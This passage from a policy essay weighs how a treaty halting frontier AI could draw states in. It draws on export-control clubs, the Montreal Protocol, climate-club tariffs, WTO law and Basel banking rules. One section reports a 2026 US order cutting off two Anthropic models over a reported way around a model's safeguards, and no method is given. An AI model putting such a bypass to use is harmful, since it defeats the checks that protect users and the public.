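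Pax Silica is also a poor starting point for a treaty on AI safety. In June, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI under the initiative. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The group could help its members track chips and compare export licences, but they have not agreed to stop building anything.

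### Ways to limit a rival's veto

Majority voting would prevent a single member from blocking a proposal. If Wassenaar could add items to its lists with the votes of three quarters of its 42 members, Russia would need ten others to help it block an addition. But the lists are not legally binding and take effect only through national law, so an outvoted member could ignore them. It is also hard to persuade a rival to accept majority voting if it expects to lose. In a chip club of the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and China that needed four votes to pass a rule, the other four could outvote China whenever they agreed. China would probably accept this only for technical matters, such as updating the description of a controlled machine.

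Entry conditions test a state on the day it joins, and its behaviour can change later. Russia joined Wassenaar 26 years before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Conditions can still close loopholes, and the Pakistani reactors show that the first to close is the one for existing contracts. A state that joins a chip club should have to list every existing supply contract, with quantities and end dates, and any contract missing from the list should get no exemption. Otherwise the state could use a vague cooperation agreement to justify selling hundreds of thousands of chips.

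A club could suspend a member if all the others agree. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe used such a rule, known as consensus minus one, against Yugoslavia in 1992. The rule fails if even one other member sides with the accused state. India might well refuse to suspend Russia from Wassenaar, for example, since Russia supported India's own admission in 2017. Suspension is also little use against a state that the agreement can't do without, such as China in a halt.

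Like-minded members can instead form an inner group with stricter controls, as they have done outside Wassenaar. This suits chip-making machines because few countries supply them. The Netherlands alone can withhold the most advanced ones. Other machines come from several countries, including the United States and Japan, so a single supplier outside the group could undo much of the effect of its controls on them.

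Drafters can also change what happens when members disagree. COCOM members had to agree before a sale could go ahead, whereas Wassenaar members have to agree before a new control can be added. COCOM's rule is safer for a club that wants to keep dangerous technology scarce, because a rival that obstructed decisions would block sales and leave the restrictions in place.

The MIRI draft takes this approach to chip-making machines by requiring the Executive Council's consensus for their sale. But the rule would let the United States and China obstruct each other's suppliers. If it covers established chipmakers as well as new ones, China could delay a South Korean factory's order for a Dutch machine to win an unrelated concession. The treaty could reduce this risk by giving inspected factories a standing right to spare parts and replacement machines, and by requiring consensus only for machines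 that add capacity.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used deadlock in a similar way. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions, but they would return 30 days after a party to the deal reported a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions, because it did not require a vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure to restore sanctions in 2025, but it could not make Russia and China comply, and both refused to recognise the result.

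### Whether China could join

The Soviet Union could help found the NSG because the group's rules targeted third countries. COCOM's rules targeted the Soviet Union itself, and Russia got a seat only after the members had abolished COCOM and written new rules. Similarly, China joined the NSG, whose main purpose it shared, but could not have joined COCOM while it was one of the targets. In *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (2022), Ford thought the major powers probably still shared some interest in stopping the spread of chemical and biological weapons. This suggests that rivals can cooperate on some controls while competing over others.

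Pax Silica is much closer to COCOM in this respect. One of its aims is to reduce its members' dependence on China for rare earths and other critical minerals, so China would be joining a group that wants to buy less from it. China's foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by objecting to "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI, but the objection was not a request to join, and the members have little reason to offer China a place. If Washington and Beijing agreed to a halt, they would need a new body to control chips, with rules aimed at states outside the treaty and at hidden data centres inside member states.

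China should be in that body from the start, while it is still a minor supplier with few foreign contracts it could ask to exempt. Waiting until it exports chips on a large scale would repeat the problem of the Pakistani reactors. If left out, China could also supply countries that the members had cut off, as France could have done in the 1970s.

COCOM ended more than two years before its replacement, Wassenaar, began work. COCOM's members promised to continue their controls in the meantime, but they could no longer veto one another's sales. A similar gap in chip controls would be harmful, because by the end of it, better training methods could greatly reduce the number of chips needed for a given model. The United States and its allies should therefore keep their present controls on China until inspectors have registered its large chip clusters, and then relax them only for chips in monitored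 facilities.

China would want protection against a sudden return of the controls. The treaty could suspend them while inspectors had access and restore them only if the inspectors reported that China had denied them access for 30 days, not on an accusation from Washington alone. China could suspend its limits on mineral exports on the same terms, so the United States would also lose something by turning inspectors away.

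The new body should receive a record of every chip order a member refuses. NSG members have never agreed to give the International Atomic Energy Agency their records of refused sales, because some worry about commercial secrets. Chip companies would have the same worry, particularly if the records went to both superpowers. The founders could let the inspectors keep customers' names confidential and tell governments only when several refused orders appeared to come from the same buyer.

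## How the Montreal Protocol reached every state

Every UN member state now belongs to the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The treaty gave no member the power to keep an applicant out, whereas one member of the supplier clubs can do so for years. The protocol has ended nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosols, foams and solvents. CFCs rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

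The Montreal Protocol was open to every state from the first day and was small only because few joined at first, though people sometimes describe it as a small club that later admitted others. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) invited all states to the final conference, and 55 took part, according to its *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987). Twenty-four of them signed on 16 September 1987, along with the European Community. Eight of the 24 were developing countries, including Egypt, Kenya and Mexico. China took part but didn't sign, and India sent only observers. Article 15 kept the protocol open for signature by any state for a year, and after that latecomers could accede without anyone's approval.

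### From 24 signatures to 196 parties

The table counts ratifications and accessions using the dates in UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2009). It includes the European Community and leaves out states that have since dissolved.

| Date | Parties | What happened around then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 1988 | 30 | The protocol took effect the next day |
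| End of 1989 | 52 | A ban on CFC imports from non-parties began the next day |
| End of 1990 | 65 | The parties had created a fund for developing countries in June |
| End of 1991 | 73 | China had joined in June |
| End of 1992 | 96 | South Korea, India and Indonesia had joined |
| End of 1993 | 130 | Tighter trade restrictions had begun |
| End of 1996 | 160 | Rich countries had stopped nearly all use of new CFCs |
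| September 2009 | 196 | Timor-Leste joined, the last state then outside |

InforMEA, a UN database of environmental treaties, lists two more accessions. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, joined in 2012, and Palestine joined in 2019.

The rules became much stricter over the same period. The original text required rich countries to halve their CFC use by 1998, but by 1992 the parties had agreed to end it by the start of 1996. They made many of these changes through "adjustments", which a two-thirds majority can adopt and which then bind every party without ratification. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) describes how the voting rule also changed. At first, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. Since the 1990 amendments, it has had to include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest,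 so neither group can impose a faster timetable on the other.

### The entry rule

Under Article 16, the protocol could take effect only once at least eleven governments had ratified it and they accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) reports that American industries used a third of all CFCs in 1987. If the United States had stayed out, nearly every other consuming country would have had to ratify. The European Community and seven of its members ratified on 16 December 1988, two weeks before the target date for the protocol to take effect.

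A share of the restricted activity is a better test for an AI treaty's entry into force than shares of GDP and population, which the middle-power proposal uses. But Montreal's two-thirds threshold would not work for AI, because the United States has 72% of recently added AI compute and could meet it alone. China has about 10%, so its ratification would be necessary only if the threshold were above 90%, which the two countries could not meet by themselves because together they have 82%. A treaty for a halt that needs both countries should therefore name them in its entry-into-force rule.

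### The ban on trade with outsiders

Article 4 restricted trade with non-parties in several steps. From January 1990, parties had to ban CFC imports from non-parties. The ban threatened few countries, because most non-parties bought their CFCs and had none to sell.

The restrictions that began in 1993 were more serious. The protocol defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and from January 1993 parties could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. If a country made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-party, its consumption had previously counted as 80 tonnes. It now counted as 100, and the country would have to cut its own use to stay within its limit. According to the OECD, this gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join. The 1990 amendments went further and banned the exports altogether. A ban on importing products that contain CFCs, such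 as refrigerators and car air conditioners, also began in 1993.

The negotiators considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. Experts found such a ban unworkable, and the parties never adopted it.

Under Article 4, the parties could exempt any non-party state from the import bans if it met the limits, applied the same trade restrictions and submitted its data. A government with political reasons for not signing could therefore keep its trade. A similar clause in an AI treaty would suit Taiwan, which has followed the ozone rules for decades without being able to join. The Article 4 exemption mentions only states, however, so the drafters of an AI treaty would need to add territories.

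### Delay and money for developing countries

Article 5 let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year. The negotiators thought the delay would do little extra harm because these countries used so little. But China and India had about two billion people between them, so at 0.3 kilograms each they could have used 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of world use in 1986.

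Neither China nor India would join on those terms. In June 1990, Gallagher notes, representatives of sixty countries met in London to renegotiate the protocol. They created a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover developing countries' compliance costs. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million to come if China and India joined. China acceded in June 1991 and India a year later, and each accepted the London amendment on the day it joined the protocol. China had already joined the parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, in September 1989, so it was willing to accept the general framework but waited for the money before accepting limits.

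*Who will win the ozone game*, a game-theoretic study, argues that developing countries failed to exploit a strong bargaining position and that the ten-year delay made the agreement less stable. The first point is convincing, because the extra $80 million was tiny compared with the damage that Chinese and Indian growth in CFC use could have done. The second was a reasonable worry, since a country could join, benefit from ten years of trade and then refuse to cut its CFC use. In 2000 DeSombre still thought it an open question whether large developing countries would phase out CFCs. They did so by 2010, while the fund was still making payments.

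### Why the first states joined

Joining was an easy decision for the United States. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in long-run benefits, mostly by preventing cancer deaths. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) contrasts Ronald Reagan, who welcomed the Senate's unanimous approval of the protocol, with a later president who opposed the Kyoto climate agreement as harmful to the American economy.

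Industry's position also changed. DuPont, the main American producer, announced in October 1986 that substitutes could be on sale in volume within five years with the right incentives. American companies expected strict rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face them too, as DeSombre explains. Those developing substitutes also stood to gain customers abroad.

The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler concluded in 1997 that states would have made most of the early cuts in CFC emissions without the Montreal Protocol (cited in Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol is not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). They examined how much about 60 countries reduced emissions between 1986 and 1989, before the protocol required any cuts. Many had already made substantial reductions, and richer and politically freer countries tended to cut more. One would expect this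 pattern if each government were acting in its own interest, without a treaty to change its incentives.

The finding is probably right about the rich countries that joined first, though some of their companies may have cut CFCs early because they expected the treaty. It doesn't explain why another hundred states joined, or why the parties went from halving CFC use to ending it. The data end before the trade ban, the fund and the stricter timetable took effect.

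### Why the others followed

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, attributes later participation mainly to the trade restrictions. He argues that the threat to impose them was credible because members had their own reason to do so, since a ban would keep CFC production from moving to countries without limits. In his account, the threat was enough, and members never had to impose the restrictions.

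The threat of losing trade gets stronger as more countries join. Suppose a country saves 2 units by staying out but would lose 5 if it could not trade CFCs with anyone. If its loss is proportional to the members' share of the market, it should join once they hold more than 40%. The protocol could not take effect until governments with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the loss would have been at least 3.3 units from the start, more than the 2 saved by staying out.

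The dates provide a rough check. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) models ratification as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join. In the model, ratifications speed each other up if new members make joining more attractive to the rest, and slow down if new members make free-riding more attractive. UNEP's list shows only eight states joining in 1991, but 34 from October 1992 to June 1993, around the start of the tighter trade restrictions. The 34 exclude the Czech Republic and Slovakia, which inherited Czechoslovakia's membership. Dominica, Grenada, Jamaica, Lebanon and Peru all joined on 31 March 1993, which a note by the British government's Global Atmosphere Division gives as the deadline for non-parties to claim the exemption from the trade controls.

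All this was probably not a coincidence, but the restrictions were not the only reason to join. The fund was already paying for projects, and a developing country that joined in 1993 faced no limit on CFCs until 1999. Joining kept its trade open, gave it access to money and cost it almost nothing for six years, so a much weaker threat might have had the same effect.

Other research supports a role for trade. Duncan Brack's 1996 book concluded, according to Routledge's summary, that the trade provisions contributed significantly to attracting signatories. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that countries ratified the protocol's later amendments faster when they had liberalised trade. This is only a correlation, and governments that favour open trade may also be more inclined to join treaties.

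The restrictions can't explain why the earliest developing countries joined. More than 20 had joined by the end of 1989, when the fund didn't yet exist and the import ban threatened few of them. Some, such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, exported electrical goods and had reason to fear the later ban on products. Countries such as Burkina Faso had much less to lose, and the ten-year delay probably mattered more to them.

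Money seems to have been decisive for China and India. Both had large home markets and could make their own CFCs, so a trade ban would have hurt them less than it hurt a small importer. South Korea was more exposed to the ban because it sold cars and appliances to countries that had joined. It acceded in February 1992, about a year before the ban on products.

### How frontier AI compares

Barrett himself calls the starting conditions for the ozone treaty "unusually favourable", and several of them are missing for AI.

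A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and frontier AI is at least as concentrated. But both technologies could spread. China and India could build their own CFC plants, just as more states will be able to train today's frontier models.

The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. A halt on frontier AI would give the leading AI companies no such replacement. They could keep selling their existing models, and might be protected from competition, but they would lose the far larger market they are investing for. A treaty that only required safety testing would be closer to the ozone case. A company that already tests its models carefully would want its rivals to do the same, which may be one reason ten companies signed the Paris Call.

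**Cost of compliance.** CFCs looked indispensable in 1987. The OECD cites estimates that American equipment worth more than $128 billion depended on them. Industry predicted that replacing them would be slow and expensive, but it cost much less than expected. By July 2007, rich countries had paid only $2.27 billion into the fund, less than the $3.1 billion cost of the chips needed to match Grok 4. A fund of that size couldn't compensate China for giving up frontier AI, but it could easily cover what a small country spends on inspections and reporting.

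**Agreement on the harm.** British researchers reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments adopted the protocol before scientists had shown that CFCs were causing it. This is encouraging for AI because it means negotiators don't need complete proof. But the hole was a visible warning that came while the damage was still reversible, and later measurements helped persuade governments to tighten the limits. A dangerous AI system might appear without such a warning, and governments still disagree about how likely such a system is.

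The biggest difference between CFCs and frontier AI is the military value of defecting. A country that secretly trained the best AI model could gain a lasting advantage over everyone else, whereas secretly making CFCs gave a country cheap refrigerators and no power over its neighbours. Cheating on CFCs was also easier to detect, because air samples can reveal CFC emissions but not a training run. In 2018 scientists reported from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the authorities there acted.

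The ten-year delay would be the worst part of the protocol to copy into a halt. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, by the end of the delay one H100 could train in about twelve hours a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today. An AI treaty could let poorer members delay their payments and some of their reporting, but the training limit would have to apply from the day they joined.

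An AI treaty should also create its fund earlier than the Montreal Protocol did. The protocol had only 65 parties two years after it took effect and 145 after six years, a pace that would be barely fast enough for an AI halt. China and India joined within about two years of the decision to create the fund, but that decision came nearly three years after the first signatures. An AI treaty could save much of that time by including the money in its original text, with a fixed amount for each large country that joins by a certain date.

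## Using trade penalties to bring states in

The ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members mainly pressured countries that gave up little by joining. Some countries would give up far more by joining an AI treaty, so its founders would need to know how heavy a trade penalty must be to bring them in and whether the founders themselves could bear the economic losses from imposing it.

A penalty brings a state in only if staying out would leave that state worse off than complying, after counting any benefits that only members get. The members must also expect to gain more from imposing the penalty than they lose by it. A ban on chip exports, for example, loses customers for the members' own chip companies. If the members expect to lose more than they gain, the outsider can guess that they won't carry out the threat.

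A small tariff can leave the country that imposes it better off. Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, explain that when a large buyer taxes imports, its demand falls and foreign sellers have to lower their prices. The gain from lower prices grows in proportion to the tariff, but the loss from reduced trade grows with its square, so the country benefits only if the tariff is low.

### Nordhaus's climate club

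Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, tested whether low tariffs could hold a climate agreement together. Each club member sets a minimum domestic price on carbon dioxide emissions and puts the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The model divides the world into 15 regions and combines four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10%. For each of the 44 combinations, Nordhaus searched for a club that no region or group of regions would want to leave or join.

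No region joins without a tariff. With one, the result depends on how much the club demands:

| Carbon price per tonne | Emissions cut if all join | Who joins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $12.50 | 9% | Everyone, at tariffs of about 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | All but six regions at 1%, everyone at about 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | About three regions at 2%, all but two at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | About four regions at 9%, and still not everyone at 10% |

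Nordhaus analyzes the United States' decision whether to join at a carbon price of $25 and a tariff of 4%, assuming the other rich countries have already joined. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Benefit from less climate damage | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Effect of the tariffs | 36.7 | −15.6 |
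| Total | 35.5 | −8.6 |

The United States would gain $44.1 billion by joining an agreement that imposes tariffs on non-members, but without the tariffs it would be $8.2 billion better off outside the agreement. Most of the gain from joining is tariff revenue from countries still outside, which would disappear if they joined too. Without that revenue, the United States would still be better off joining, but by only $7.4 billion.

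A given tariff draws in fewer regions as the club's carbon price rises. In the model, raising the price from $25 to $100 makes the emissions cut four times as large. The cost of cutting rises with the square of the cut, so it becomes sixteen times as large, while the tariff costs an outsider no more than before. Most regions then prefer to pay the tariff. Regions with carbon-intensive economies are the hardest to recruit. South Africa joined in 45% of the cases with a tariff, compared with 88% for Canada.

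Joining a halt on frontier AI would be like the $12.50 case for a country with no frontier developer, but much closer to the $100 case for the United States or China. The comparison is loose because Nordhaus's model has no catastrophic threshold, and he accepts that adding one would raise different problems.

### When outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus assumed that governments would amend trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation. Hagen and Schneider removed that assumption. They used a similar set of 15 regions and let outsiders put the same tariff on the members' goods.

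With a 2% tariff and no retaliation, each of the four largest economies would gain by starting a climate club alone. With retaliation, starting alone would cost between about $10 billion a year for the United States and $30 billion for China. Retaliation hits most of a small club's trade, because most of it is with outsiders. When a club is large, the few remaining outsiders suffer more than the members do. Tariffs therefore strengthen a club above a certain size and break up one below it. When Hagen and Schneider, in *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, put the damage from carbon at $50 a tonne or more, a club with 32% of the world's GDP was stable without tariffs but fell apart if it introduced them. They add that a climate club can't use sanctions successfully without both Europe and the United States.

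Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, are more optimistic, although outsiders can retaliate in their model too. If the EU and the United States lead the club, every country joins at carbon prices of up to $53. If China is also a leader, the limit rises to $89, and the club achieves 68% of the ideal cut in emissions. The results probably differ because Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's founders are committed to staying, whereas Hagen and Schneider let every member reconsider. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's penalties are also higher, with a median of about 17%.

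Even a very heavy penalty may not bring in the states that would lose the most by joining. Bourany (2024) finds that the best climate club would combine a $110 carbon tax with a 50% tariff and still leave out several fossil-fuel producers.

### Europe's carbon border charge

Since January 2026, the EU has charged importers for the emissions released in making steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. According to IISD (2026), exporters can reduce the cost if their own country prices carbon. The charge rises with the emissions from each product and is much narrower than Nordhaus's tariff. WBCSD's *Carbon Border Mechanisms* (2026) estimates that it covers 4.7% of EU imports.

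Farrokhi and Lashkaripour calculate that even ideal carbon border taxes would achieve only 3.4% of what worldwide carbon pricing could. Such taxes don't cover anything a country makes for its own use. In their model, the taxes are also based on industry averages, so a factory can't lower its bill by becoming cleaner. This second problem is smaller under the EU charge, because exporters can submit verified data on their actual emissions.

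The penalty is small for most countries. Down To Earth cites an estimate that the covered goods India sells to the EU are worth about 0.2% of its GDP, and that a carbon price of €100 would add 25% to their cost. The added cost would equal about 0.05% of India's GDP. The covered goods make up about 1.8% of China's exports, according to China Briefing's *EU CBAM 2026* (2026).

Governments have reacted anyway. An AFP report carried by Premium Beauty News describes China expanding its carbon pricing, Turkey launching a scheme after years of preparation, and Japan citing the charge as a reason for its own policies. They acted well before the first payments. Importers don't have to hand over certificates for 2026 until September 2027, according to ICAP. This is an easy concession because a carbon price at home lets a government collect money that would otherwise go to Brussels. China has also threatened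 to retaliate (S&P Global, 2026).

This is encouraging for the less demanding parts of an AI treaty, such as reporting rules or safety tests that a government was already considering, but it is poor evidence that a similar charge could make a country give up its leading AI companies.

### Penalties in the AI proposals

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. An international AI agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier developers, and uncertified countries could not import the most advanced chips. Governments would first register every such chip under a unique number, then track its owners with random audits. Later they would add security features to the chips and make supply depend on the agency's safeguards.

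Chips suit trade penalties because few companies make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between six and 59 manufacturers. But Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less useful if better algorithms reduced the need for chips.

Under the MIRI draft, members would by default not sell chips or chip-making machines to non-parties, whatever those states' domestic rules. If that failed to bring a state in, members could use wider economic sanctions and visa bans. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by both superpowers could attract nearly every other state.

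Amodei's coalition would deny chips to adversaries and let its members share chips and chip-making machines freely. Amodei also wants other democracies to match American export controls, and supports two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, that would tighten them. The promise of shared chips gives friendly countries little new reason to join, because most can already buy American chips. To give them a stronger reason, the coalition would have to be willing to cut off a friendly country that stayed out, and it's hard to imagine Washington doing that to Japan or Germany.

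The middle-power agreement would begin without either superpower. Its members would stop selling AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services. Penalties would become harsher with each red line an outsider crossed, from targeted sanctions to broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members would also claim a right to use force. The plan's designers accept that even isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach.

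### The June 2026 order

The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly a government can withdraw access to AI. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that on 12 June the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all customers that day. The Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Bove (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had restored access.

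Anthropic understood the order to be about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The US government wasn't trying to recruit states to an agreement, so the episode can't show what a government would concede to regain access. It suggests that withholding a single company's best model gives less leverage than it might seem. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the company argued that rival models could already do what had alarmed the US government. For exclusion to put strong pressure on a state, a coalition would have to withhold comparable models made by all its developers at once.

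The order also hurt the side that imposed it. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) emphasises the damage to Anthropic's business. A coalition could avoid much of this damage if its companies could tell members' citizens from outsiders. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality.

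### Three outsiders

The table compares what a trade penalty might cost three kinds of outsider each year with what complying with a halt might cost them. The amounts are illustrative assumptions, not forecasts.

| Outsider | Cost of the penalty | Cost of complying | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip importer with no frontier firm | $1 billion | $20 million | Joins |
| Gulf state that hosts data centres | $3 billion on average | $2 billion | Joins, unless banned work pays very well |
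| Superpower outside a middle-power club | $60 billion | $1.5 trillion | Stays out and may retaliate |

The chip importer has a GDP of $500 billion and spends $2 billion a year on AI chips, which bring it $3 billion in benefits. If treaty members stop selling to it, it loses the $1 billion difference, or 0.2% of GDP. Complying costs only $20 million, for inspections and paperwork. The country should join even if it could smuggle in nine tenths of the chips it needs, because it would still lose $100 million, five times the cost of complying. The threat to stop selling is credible while chips are scarce, because the members' companies can sell them to other buyers.

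The Gulf state's companies make a profit of $5 billion a year renting out chips, $2 billion of it from training runs that the treaty would ban. If the state joins, they keep $3 billion a year, or $15 billion over five years. If it stays out, they can't replace chips that wear out, and a fifth of their current chips do so each year. Their profits then fall from $4 billion in the first year to nothing in the fifth, for a total of $10 billion.

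Joining is better over five years, but staying out pays more in the first year, so a government that wants revenue quickly might wait to join. The treaty could also make the country's data centres more valuable, because developers who can't train elsewhere would pay extra to train there. If they paid more than 1.5 times the normal rate, the country would do better outside even over five years. Members would need a penalty that takes effect sooner, such as barring their own companies from renting the country's chips for any purpose.

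Suppose the middle-power club inflicts the same proportional loss on the United States, 0.2% of GDP. That would be about twice as severe as the 4% tariff in Nordhaus's example. If the US government expects frontier AI to add 5% to GDP, the penalty is one twenty-fifth of what the country would give up by joining, and even a penalty ten times as large would fail. That comparison leaves out any military advantage. Hagen and Schneider cite a 2017 study by Böhringer and Rutherford, which found that even a trade war was not a credible way to force the United States back into the Paris climate agreement.

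A government worried about the dangers of AI would join without a penalty if it valued the reduction in risk at more than the $1.5 trillion a year that joining would cost it. The $60 billion penalty would change its decision only if it valued the reduction at between $1.44 trillion and $1.5 trillion. The club would therefore probably achieve more by presenting better evidence of the danger than by raising tariffs.

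Retaliation makes the club's position worse. A club that had just reached its threshold of 20% of world GDP would have a smaller economy than the United States, and its share would be well below the 32% that was too small in Hagen and Schneider's simulations. American companies also supply most of its chips and best models. If the Netherlands and Japan were members, the club could still refuse to sell chip-making machines. That would slow the United States' supply of new chips even if it did not persuade the country to join, but it would not affect the chips already in American data centres.

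### What trade law allows

Nearly all the states concerned belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules restrict most of these penalties. Under Article I of the GATT, the WTO's agreement on goods, a member that gives one country's products an advantage must give it to the same products from every other member. A higher tariff on states outside an AI treaty would break this rule. Article XI forbids quotas and bans on imports and exports, so it would rule out banning chip exports to non-parties.

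Article XX permits exceptions for several kinds of measures, including those "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health", as long as they don't discriminate unjustifiably between countries in the same position. The best-known case concerns an American ban on shrimp from countries that didn't make fishing boats protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the ban was applied, because the United States had insisted on rules essentially the same as its own and had negotiated seriously with only some of the exporters. The United States then began to accept other programmes that were equally effective and offered to negotiate with the rest of the exporters, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

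An AI treaty would have a better chance under Article XX if it penalised unsafe practices rather than failure to sign. Belfield's certification would suit this approach well if the agency accepted different national rules that gave equal protection.

Article XXI lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security, in circumstances that include military supply and an "emergency in international relations". The United States argues that each government decides for itself whether this applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019 a panel accepted Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory, but only after checking that an emergency existed and that the limits were plausibly connected to it. In 2022 another panel rejected the American argument that security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium, because a worldwide glut of steel was not an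 emergency of that kind. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since 2019, so the ruling never became binding.

A ban on selling advanced chips should be easier to defend under Article XXI than a general tariff, because the chips have military uses. A club would find it much harder to justify taxing a country's textiles because of its AI laboratories. In practice, the legal risk may be small for a powerful country. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States has kept them.

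A treaty could get firmer legal backing from a binding Security Council resolution, which would protect the members because Article XXI also covers action that the UN Charter requires for peace and security. The United States and China could seek a resolution for a halt they led, though Britain, France and Russia could each veto it. A middle-power club could not get one against a superpower, which would veto it.

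The alternative is a WTO waiver. In 2003 the WTO granted one for bans on trading rough diamonds with countries outside the Kimberley Process, a scheme to stop rebel groups from funding wars with diamonds. A waiver formally needs the support of three quarters of WTO members, but members usually decide by consensus, so a superpower could probably block a waiver aimed at it.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention limits trade

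The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, restricts trade with non-parties according to how dangerous each chemical is. Parties may supply the chemicals on its first list, such as the nerve agent sarin, only to other parties and only for a few purposes, including medical research. The second list contains chemicals with some commercial uses, and the treaty has banned trade in them with non-parties since April 2000. Parties may still sell the common industrial chemicals on the third list to a non-party if its government certifies that they are for peaceful use.

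The prospect of these trade limits helped bring the United States into the Chemical Weapons Convention. The American chemical industry warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the country stayed out, and the Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect. But complying required little change, because the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have still not joined, despite the trade limits.

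An AI treaty could use similar lists. Members would sell chip-making machines and advanced AI chips only to one another, and would sell ordinary graphics cards to non-parties that certified their use. The ban on AI chips should start on the treaty's first day, because a three-year delay like the one before the ban on the second list would give outsiders time to stockpile chips. Any general tariff should wait until the club is large enough to withstand retaliation.

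## Spreading standards to states that are not members

Some rules spread to states outside an agreement without trade penalties. *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Jones and Zeitz, 2017) reports that by 2005, regulators in more than 120 countries were applying a bank capital rule written by a committee of about a dozen rich countries. The other countries had no vote on the rule and, unlike the adherents of the missile regime, had promised the committee nothing. An AI club could reach many states this way, but only with rules that outsiders gain by copying.

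### How a rule for a dozen countries spread

The West German bank Herstatt failed in 1974, disrupting banks in other countries. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of rich economies, responded by setting up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision at the end of that year, according to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*. The committee's standards aren't legally binding.

In 1988 the committee agreed that international banks must have capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital mostly means shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Company loans counted in full and home mortgages at half, so a bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million in company loans and $4 million for the same amount in mortgages.

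Members had until the end of 1992 to apply the rule, and by then many non-members with international banks were applying it too. Quillin notes that the rule spread without an enforcement mechanism or any systematic campaign to promote it.

The Basel Committee had 13 member countries in 2001. In 2009, after the financial crisis, it expanded and admitted developing countries for the first time, including China, India and Brazil. The new members had already adopted a relatively large part of its second set of rules, Basel II, but they were probably admitted more because of the size of their economies. The committee now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions.

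### Why outsiders copied it

One reason non-member states adopted the Basel banking standards was to keep access to members' markets. The US Federal Reserve may license a foreign bank only if authorities in its home country supervise the whole bank properly. *Financial convergence in the financial periphery* (Jones and Zeitz, 2019) reports that in the 2000s American and European regulators used the Basel standards as their common reference when judging home-country supervision. *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?* (Chey, 2007) found that South Korea and Taiwan adopted the 1988 Basel rule mainly because their regulators feared that foreign markets would close to banks that didn't comply.

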